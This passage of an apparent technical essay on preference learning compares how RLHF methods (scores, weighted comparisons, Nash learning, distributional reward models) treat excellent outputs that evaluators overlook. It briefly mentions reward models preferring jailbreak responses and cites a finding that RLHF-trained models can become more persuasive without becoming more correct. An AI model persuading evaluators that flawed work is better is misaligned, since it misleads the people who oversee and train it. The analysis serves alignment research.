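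*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* blames the KL penalty, which it says causes models to overweight majority opinions. The penalty combines two quantities. Entropy measures how spread out the model's outputs are, and cross-entropy measures how unlikely those outputs would have been under the starting model. The paper proposes giving them separate weights. If these are $a$ for entropy and $b$ for cross-entropy, the exact solution becomes

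$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)^{\,b/a}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{a}\right).$$

If the six-line proof and the textbook proof start with equal shares at $p=0.4$, and both weights are 0.1, the six-line proof's share falls to 1.7%, as before. Raising the entropy weight to 1 brings it back to 40%, the same as its share of the votes, though the better proof is still the less common one. The form of the penalty can therefore explain why a small majority produces nearly uniform output, but not why the textbook proof has the majority.

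Evidence conflicts on how much variety models lose before preference training. In the Tulu models, diversity fell considerably during supervised fine-tuning. However, *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved diversity and DPO reduced it. After alignment, 40% to 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a factual benchmark, produced answers that all had essentially the same meaning. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces a related failure to training on instructions.

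Variety can fall without preference data. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) fitted thousands of small models to samples from an artificial language. Models that began with a concentrated distribution could end up less varied than the language. Lost variety is therefore weak evidence about evaluators unless researchers compare the same model before and after preference training.

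### Similar answers from different models

Models from different developers also give similar responses. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. In 79% of cases, a single model's responses to a prompt had an average similarity above 0.8, on a scale where 1 means that the texts have essentially the same meaning. Average similarity between responses from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues do not identify the cause, but mention pretraining data, alignment and contamination with other models' output as possibilities.

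Similarity above 0.8 may be less remarkable than it sounds. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20% to 32% of response pairs that answer the same prompt with clearly different ideas still exceed this level. Pairs in the original study exceeded it about two to three times as often, so this doesn't explain all of their similarity. Neither study collected human answers to the same prompts, so we don't know how much more varied people's answers would be.

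Schaeffer and colleagues also tested 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. When asked for a metaphor about time, these models compared it to a river in 80.5% of 750 responses. The next most common image, a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and some responses offered several metaphors. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested, and changing the prompt reliably increased diversity. Current models can evidently still converge on one answer, but they can also produce others.

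These results don't show that the rarer answers are better. A perceptive evaluator might prefer the river metaphor, and training that reliably selected the best metaphor would also reduce variety. To show that evaluators miss merit, a study would have to find that some of the rare answers are better by an independent standard, and that evaluators reject those answers because they don't recognize what makes them better.

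The human judgments in *Artificial Hivemind* could help with this search. Twenty-five people rated each of 750 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people judged each of 500 pairs. Jiang and colleagues report that reward models matched average human ratings less well where people disagreed and where responses were similar in quality. We would expect some of this from any judge, because an average of widely scattered ratings is less precise, and there is less variation to predict when responses are nearly equal in quality.

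Looking for responses that some people rated near 5 and others near 1 would be more informative. The running example predicts this pattern for excellent outputs, while a bland output should get mostly middling ratings. Differences in taste would produce the same split, so researchers would still have to explain the merits of these responses and ask for new ratings, with ordinary responses as a control.

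## What proposed remedies would and would not correct

If comparisons go wrong because they leave out amounts, developers could ask for amounts. Suppose evaluators score each proof by how much it seems to be worth, so the textbook proof gets 1 and the six-line proof gets 3 or 0, depending on whether they notice its merit. The developers fit a reward model by least squares, which means choosing the scores with the smallest average squared error. With $p=0.4$, the error for the six-line proof is

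$$0.4\,(s-3)^2+0.6\,s^2,$$

which is smallest at $s=1.2$. In general, the fitted score is the average impression, $3p$. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least squares always recovers the average utility over the hidden context.

The excellent output therefore ranks first once $p$ exceeds one third. Its rivals play no part in the calculation, so flawed outputs in the candidate pool can't hold it back. If the language model starts out writing the two proofs equally often, training at $p=0.4$ and $\beta=0.1$ raises the six-line proof's share to 88%. The average worth is then 2.76, compared with 1.03 after training on comparisons. (The rewards are in units of worth here, not Bradley–Terry points, so the same $\beta$ doesn't mean quite the same thing in both cases.)

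Averaged scores still rank the six-line proof below the textbook proof when $p$ is less than one third. At $p=0.3$, the six-line proof scores 0.9 and loses only narrowly. With $\beta=0.1$, it keeps a share of 27%, whereas pairwise comparisons would leave it 0.02%. For the difficult poem, 0.9 is the correct average, so these scores give the right answer at every $p$.

This assumes that a score of 3 means three times as much benefit as a score of 1. Suppose evaluators instead give one star to a flawed proof, four to the textbook proof, and five to the six-line proof if they follow it or one if they don't. The six-line proof then averages $1+4p$ stars and needs $p$ above 0.75 to rank first. An ordinary rating scale can therefore rank excellent work lower than comparisons do.

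AI judges may leave even less room to score excellent outputs above good ones. Yagubyan had two OpenAI models score pairs of good responses from 1 to 10, and the averages were 9.3 and 9.4. If a judge gives competent outputs 9.3 and apparently flawed ones 3, an excellent output needs $p$ above 0.9 to average higher than a competent one, even if it scores 10 whenever the judge recognizes its excellence.

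Willingness to pay, which Whitfill and Slocum used in their experiments, has no such ceiling. They also suggest inferring amounts from choices between lotteries. For example, an evaluator could choose between the textbook proof and a gamble that yields the six-line proof with some probability and a flawed proof otherwise. If the evaluator finds the two equally attractive when that probability is one third, they value the six-line proof three times as much as the textbook one. But people who dislike risk would ask for better odds, which would make the six-line proof seem less valuable to them than it is.

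### How reliable scores are

The usual objection to scores is that people find them hard to give. *Optimizing with comparisons*, an Arbital essay from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, explains that how good an option seems depends on what the system is capable of and what else it could have done. It is also hard to make scores both sensitive enough to register small improvements and consistent enough that noise doesn't hide them.

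Separate scores can add noise that a direct comparison would cancel, as *Estimates vs. head-to-head comparisons* explains using two projects that reduce carbon emissions. Suppose the first project saves 12 tonnes and the second saves 10. One person evaluates the first project and values a tonne at 4, while another evaluates the second and values a tonne at 5. The worse project then wins by 50 to 48. If they had compared tonnes, they would have chosen correctly. Similarly, an evaluator who scores two proofs on different days has to decide each time how much clarity is worth, and may decide differently.

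Studies of human judgments support this, though the advantage of comparisons is often small. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025), Song, Riley and colleagues had professional translators judge the same translations in different ways, and measured their agreement about which of two was better on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When the translators marked errors in one translation at a time, agreement was 0.22 for Chinese to English and 0.23 for English to German. When they saw both translations and chose between them, it was 0.24 for each language pair. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight raters also agreed more when they compared captions than when they rated them directly.

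*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer test because annotators both rated and compared the same chatbot responses. They rated each response from 1 to 5, then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. The strength of the preference closely followed the difference in helpfulness ratings, with a correlation of 0.90. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons picked up differences that the ratings missed.

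The extra detail made little difference to the trained reward models. On RewardBench, which tests whether reward models pick the better response, the best model trained only on ratings scored 93.0%, and the best one trained only on comparisons scored 92.7%. For AI judges, scores may be more reliable in one respect, since Tripathi and colleagues found that changes of style reversed far fewer verdicts when judges scored responses separately.

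Developers can average out random noise in scores, but they may need a lot of ratings. At $p=0.4$, the six-line proof leads by 0.2, and individual impressions of it have a standard deviation of 1.47. About 216 evaluators would have to score the proof for its lead to be twice the standard error. If every score of either proof also had random error with a standard deviation of 1, each proof would need about 416 ratings. A reward model can pool ratings of similar proofs, but only if it can distinguish the excellent ones from those with real gaps.

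We think scores are worth collecting when differences in benefit are large and evaluators can see them. For small differences, comparisons are probably better.

### Cheaper signals of strength

Another option is to keep the comparisons and give the stronger ones more weight. Wang and colleagues multiply the usual loss by the reported strength $m$:

$$-\,m\,\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

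Suppose evaluators who notice the six-line proof's merit report a strength of 2, and those who miss it report a strength of 1 in favor of the textbook proof. These are the true differences between their impressions. The excellent output's fitted lead is then

$$\ln\frac{2p}{1-p},$$

which is positive once $p$ exceeds one third, as it is with accurate scores. At $p=0.4$, the excellent output leads by 0.29 points, whereas without weights it trails by 0.41. Flawed outputs in the pool don't affect this threshold if developers drop ties.

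This loss raised the RewardBench score of a model trained on comparisons from 91.5% to 92.7%. But it would help in the running example only if developers kept each evaluator's judgment. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments of most pairs, kept the three most similar, and averaged them. Suppose two of five evaluators favor the six-line proof with strength 2 and three favor the textbook proof with strength 1. The average of all five judgments slightly favors the six-line proof, but the three most similar all favor the textbook proof. The filter would discard the other two judgments as outliers, though they came from the evaluators who noticed the six-line proof's merit.

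The filter removed pairs on which even the three most similar judgments differed widely, and the agreement score rose from 0.49 to 0.84. Removing pairs with no clear overall preference raised it to 0.88, compared with 0.79 for the helpfulness ratings. Filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly error, but it is risky when a minority of evaluators has seen something that the majority missed.

ResponseRank, the method that Kaufmann and colleagues propose, infers strength from information that developers may already have. It groups similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and sorts each group by a signal of strength. If the signal is response time, the fastest choices go first, on the assumption that people decide quickly when they have a strong preference. Sorting within groups keeps a naturally slow annotator from seeming indifferent. For the score gaps $s_1,\ldots,s_k$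 of the sorted comparisons, training then maximizes

$$\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_j}+e^{s_{j+1}}+\cdots+e^{s_k}+1}.$$

The formula rewards gaps that follow the sorted order. The 1 in each denominator represents an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero, which pushes every winner above its loser. For a group with one comparison, it reduces to $\sigma(s_1)$, the Bradley–Terry model.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested several signals on MultiPref, a data set in which four annotators judged each pair of responses. Using the annotators' agreement raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a newer version of the test, by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training. It also matched ordinary training with about 30% fewer comparisons. Response time didn't help, perhaps because the annotators were also answering other questions about each pair. Using the annotators' stated strength of preference raised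 accuracy by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

Agreement among evaluators helps predict preferences, but it doesn't solve the problem in the running example. At $p=0.4$, everyone prefers the competent output to the flawed one, while evaluators split 60–40 in favor of the competent output over the excellent one. Sorting by agreement would teach the reward model that the competent output is slightly better than the excellent one, when it is actually worse. For the database answers, agreement would again make fixing a typo look more important than speeding up the query. Response time could also mislead, because people may take longest over the merits that are hardest to see.

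Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, propose asking directly which of two preferences is stronger. If an evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$ more strongly than $C$ to $D$, the method trains the reward model to make the gap between $A$ and $B$ larger than the gap between $C$ and $D$:

$$-\log\sigma\big([r(A)-r(B)]-[r(C)-r(D)]\big).$$

It treats the weaker gap as fixed in each training step. Otherwise, the reward model could reduce the loss by reversing the weaker preference instead of widening the stronger gap.

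The two preferences can be about different prompts, so this method can supply some of the information that ordinary comparisons leave out. Suppose a developer asked the two people who ranked every proof and every email identically, but needed different models, whether getting the better proof or the better email mattered more. The first would say the proof and the second the email, so their data would no longer be identical.

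In an experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, Chittepu and colleagues inferred which preferences were stronger from AI judges' scores. A separate reward model scored the resulting model's outputs higher than those of ordinary DPO 62.4% of the time. A version of DPO that used the score differences themselves did about as well, at 61.3%. When GPT-4.1 labeled a smaller data set, the new method's win rate was 62.2%, compared with 56.9% for the version that used score differences. Training with the new method took 24% longer than with DPO.

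These results suggest that judgments of relative strength can stand in for numerical scores. But no humans supplied labels, so the experiments don't show how consistently people can make such judgments. GPT-4.1's answers matched the order of the score differences in 75.4% of cases. The method also uses preferences as evaluators report them, so an evaluator who mistakes the six-line proof for a flawed one will report a strong preference for the wrong proof.

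### A model that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) keeps the win rates but changes how training uses them. It replaces the reward model with a preference model, which takes two outputs together and predicts how often the first would win, without having to score each one separately.

The rest of the method is a game. Two players each choose a language model, both models answer the same prompt, and an evaluator picks a winner. Each player wants to win as often as possible. Training looks for the model that does best against its toughest opponent:

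$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

The game is the same for both players, so the solution wins at least half the time against any opponent. When both players choose it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

In the pool with one output of each kind and $p=0.55$, ordinary training ranks the excellent output second, although it wins most of its comparisons with each of the others. In the game, a player who always writes the excellent output wins more than half the time against a player who writes anything else, so the solution is to write it every time. This solution requires only that the recognition probability be above one half. Adding more flawed outputs doesn't change it, since no sensible opponent would write them.

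With limited data, the preference model can still make mistakes about pairs that it has rarely seen. A KL penalty can also bring back part of the pool effect. Munos and colleagues penalize both players for moving away from the starting model. In the resulting equilibrium, each output's starting probability grows with its average win rate against what the trained model itself writes:

$$\pi^*(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{P(y\succ\pi^*)}{\tau}\right),$$

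where $\tau$ is the weight on the penalty. If the starting model writes each kind a third of the time and $\tau=1$, the trained model writes 25% flawed, 38% competent and 37% excellent outputs. It still writes enough flawed outputs to put the competent output slightly ahead. At $\tau=0.1$, the flawed share falls to 1% and the excellent output leads by 61% to 38%.

If only 40% of evaluators notice the merit, Nash learning fails for the same reason a direct comparison does. The competent output beats both of the others, so without a penalty the solution is to write it every time. The Arbital essay proposed a similar equilibrium and accepted that it might ignore the strength of preferences, on the grounds that no alternative reliably outperforms any action in the equilibrium. The textbook proof meets that standard here, despite being worth a third as much as its rival.

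The equilibrium is equivalent to an older idea from voting theory, the maximal lottery, which is a random choice among candidates that no other random choice would beat in a majority vote. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove the equivalence and test a case with no overall winner, simulating three equally large groups whose preferences formed a cycle among red, green and blue. A model trained by a method that approximates the maximal lottery named each color about a third of the time, while one trained with RLHF converged on green. Such a method could preserve some variety in a language model's outputs, but the running example has no cycle, so its maximal lottery would still contain only one kind of output.

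Munos and colleagues tested Nash learning on summaries of online posts. With Google's PaLM 2 as the judge, summaries from one Nash-trained model were preferred to those from an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The researchers don't treat this as evidence that Nash learning is better, because the two systems depended on different learned models and hadn't been tuned thoroughly. The test also scored the models by win rate, which Nash learning aims to maximize, and it couldn't have shown that a summary was better if the judge didn't detect its quality.

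The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved for Nash learning is a good reason to consider the method for poems, but not for proofs whose merit evaluators overlook.

### Estimating a spread of utilities

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which replaces each output's single score with a distribution of possible utilities to reveal where hidden context matters. The distribution should be narrow for an output that everyone finds acceptable and wide for one that some evaluators love and others reject.

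They built two versions. The mean-and-variance version gives each output a bell curve with an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. If an evaluator prefers $a$ to $b$, the loss is

$$-\log\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below a given value. This is Thurstone's model with unequal spreads. The categorical version divides utility into evenly spaced levels and learns a probability for each, so it can represent an output whose impressions form two separate clumps.

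In the running example with $p=0.4$, a categorical model with levels 0, 1 and 2 could put the flawed output at 0, the competent output at 1, and the excellent output at 2 with probability 0.4 and at 0 otherwise. These distributions reproduce every win rate exactly and show that evaluators are divided about the excellent output. But the excellent output's estimated average is 0.8, below the competent output's 1, when its true average impression is 1.2. The developer chose the distance between levels, and the comparisons can't correct that choice. The method can therefore detect that evaluators disagree, but it can't measure how far apart their impressions are.

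Siththaranjan and colleagues tested detection of missing information on the mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels from their jailbreak experiment. The reward model's input did not identify which kind of label was used. In the mean-and-variance version, the responses explained 89% of the variation in utility with helpfulness data alone, 77% with harmlessness data alone and 53% with both. The drop correctly indicated that something was missing from the combined data.

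They then made the reward model cautious by ranking responses by the 0.01 quantile of their utility distributions, the value that a response's utility falls below only 1% of the time, rather than by average utility. In one example, a jailbreak prompt asked for an article on tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher average utility than the refusal but also a wider spread, so the cautious ranking put the refusal first.

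| Reward model trained on both kinds of data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and variance | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical model preferred the harmful response for 25 of the 187 jailbreak prompts, compared with 47 for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was two percentage points lower. The improvement came from the caution, since without it both new versions did worse than the standard model. The researchers tested only reward models and didn't train a chatbot to see whether it became harder to jailbreak.

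The same caution would rank the six-line proof below the textbook proof unless at least 99% of evaluators recognized its merit. Evaluators who miss that merit value the proof at 0, so if more than 1% miss it, its 0.01 quantile is 0, while the textbook proof's 0.01 quantile is always 1. Even if a mean-and-variance model had the right average and spread for the six-line proof, $p$ would have to be about 0.93 before that proof ranked first. A harmful response that some evaluators find helpful and a brilliant response that some find worthless both have wide distributions, so a rule that penalizes wide distributions will suppress both.

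Favoring wide distributions would be no better, since it would also reward jailbreaks and subtle errors. It would be better to have people examine the outputs with the widest distributions, which is close to what Siththaranjan and colleagues recommend. Specialists who reviewed only those outputs could spend their time on cases where a minority may have noticed something important.

### Helping evaluators notice more

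The remaining approach is to raise $p$. Small increases near one half can have a large effect. If the data contain only the competent and excellent outputs and $\beta=0.1$, raising $p$ from 0.4 to 0.6 increases the excellent output's final share from 1.7% to 98.3%.

Using expert evaluators is the most direct way to do this. Suppose experts notice the merit 90% of the time and other evaluators notice it 30% of the time. If experts make more than a third of the judgments, the excellent output wins most of its comparisons with the competent one. A developer who can't afford that many expert judgments could give each one more weight. The studies of fiction suggest that the choice of evaluators can reverse a result.

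But experts may simply like different things from ordinary readers. Suppose 90% of experts enjoy the difficult poem but only 20% of ordinary readers do. Ordinary readers then get an average value of 0.6 from it and 1 from the competent poem, so a model trained on the experts' choices would make its readers worse off. An expert judging proofs knows more about the same thing the user wants, but with poems a developer first has to decide whose enjoyment counts.

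Letting evaluators talk to one another could also help. If three evaluators each have an independent 40% chance of noticing the merit, a majority vote picks the excellent output 35% of the time. If anyone who notices the merit can explain it to the others, the group picks that output 78% of the time. Extra time could similarly give a single evaluator a second chance to notice, but it won't help someone who doesn't know the lemma and can't look it up.

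Song and colleagues' experiment suggests that the design of the task matters too. Translators who marked errors in two translations side by side agreed more than those who only chose between them, with scores of 0.25 against 0.24 for Chinese to English and 0.36 against 0.24 for English to German. They also became much more consistent about errors that appeared in both translations:

| Same error marked in both translations | One translation at a time | Side by side |
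|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 27% | 68% |
| English to German | 45% | 79% |

Some of this improvement carried over to pairs of translations that the translators hadn't seen together. Song and colleagues also report that seeing translations side by side helped translators notice subtle errors they had overlooked when they saw one at a time. Marking errors gives more detail than choosing the better translation, but choosing costs about a third less. The experiment shows that the translators became more consistent, but only suggests that they became more accurate, because it had no independent list of true errors.

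Looking for errors is also different from looking for merit. An evaluator who doesn't know the lemma and has to mark every fault in the six-line proof will probably mark the missing step as a fault. For outputs like this, evaluators would need a critique that explains why the step is valid, as well as one that searches for mistakes.

AI models could write such critiques cheaply, but an explanation can convince people that work is better than it is. Tripathi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues showing that models trained with RLHF can become more persuasive without becoming more correct. Suppose that a fifth of the short proofs are excellent and the rest have real gaps. Evaluators compare each short proof to a textbook proof worth 1, either with or without a critique to read. The win rates below are invented.

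| Critique | Excellent short proof wins | Flawed short proof wins | Average worth of the chosen proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 5% | 1.12 |
| Mostly accurate | 70% | 10% | 1.20 |
| Persuasive | 90% | 70% | 0.80 |

The persuasive critique helps excellent proofs the most, but it still makes the outcome worse than always choosing the textbook proof. A developer who tested critiques only on excellent outputs would wrongly choose it. The test also has to include outputs that look excellent but have real faults, as in the design for measuring $p$.

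Explanations don't always help AI evaluators either. Wang and colleagues trained some models to write out people's reasons for a preference before naming the better response. These models scored 88.1% on RewardBench, while a similar model that only named the better response scored 90.0%. The reasons came from the same annotators who had made the choices, so they may have added little to what the choices already reflected.

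The table below applies the remedies to a pool with one flawed, one competent and one excellent output. If the goal is to maximize average benefit, choosing the excellent proof is always right, but choosing the difficult poem is right only if $p$ exceeds one third.

| Method | Excellent output ranks first when | If evaluators overlook merit (the proof) | If tastes differ (the poem) |
|---|---|---|---|
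| Ordinary comparisons | $p>0.6$ | Wrong below 0.6 | Wrong between 1/3 and 0.6 |
| Accurate scores, averaged | $p>1/3$ | Wrong below 1/3 | Right at every $p$ |
| Comparisons weighted by accurate strength, without ties | $p>1/3$ | Wrong below 1/3 | Right at every $p$ |
| Nash learning without a KL penalty | $p>1/2$ | Wrong below 1/2 | Wrong between 1/3 and 1/2 |
| Ranking by the 0.01 quantile of true impressions | $p$ is at least 0.99 | Wrong below 0.99 | Wrong between 1/3 and 0.99 |
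| Experts or accurate critiques | The higher $p$ passes the threshold of the training method | Can correct the error | Can put experts' taste ahead of readers' |
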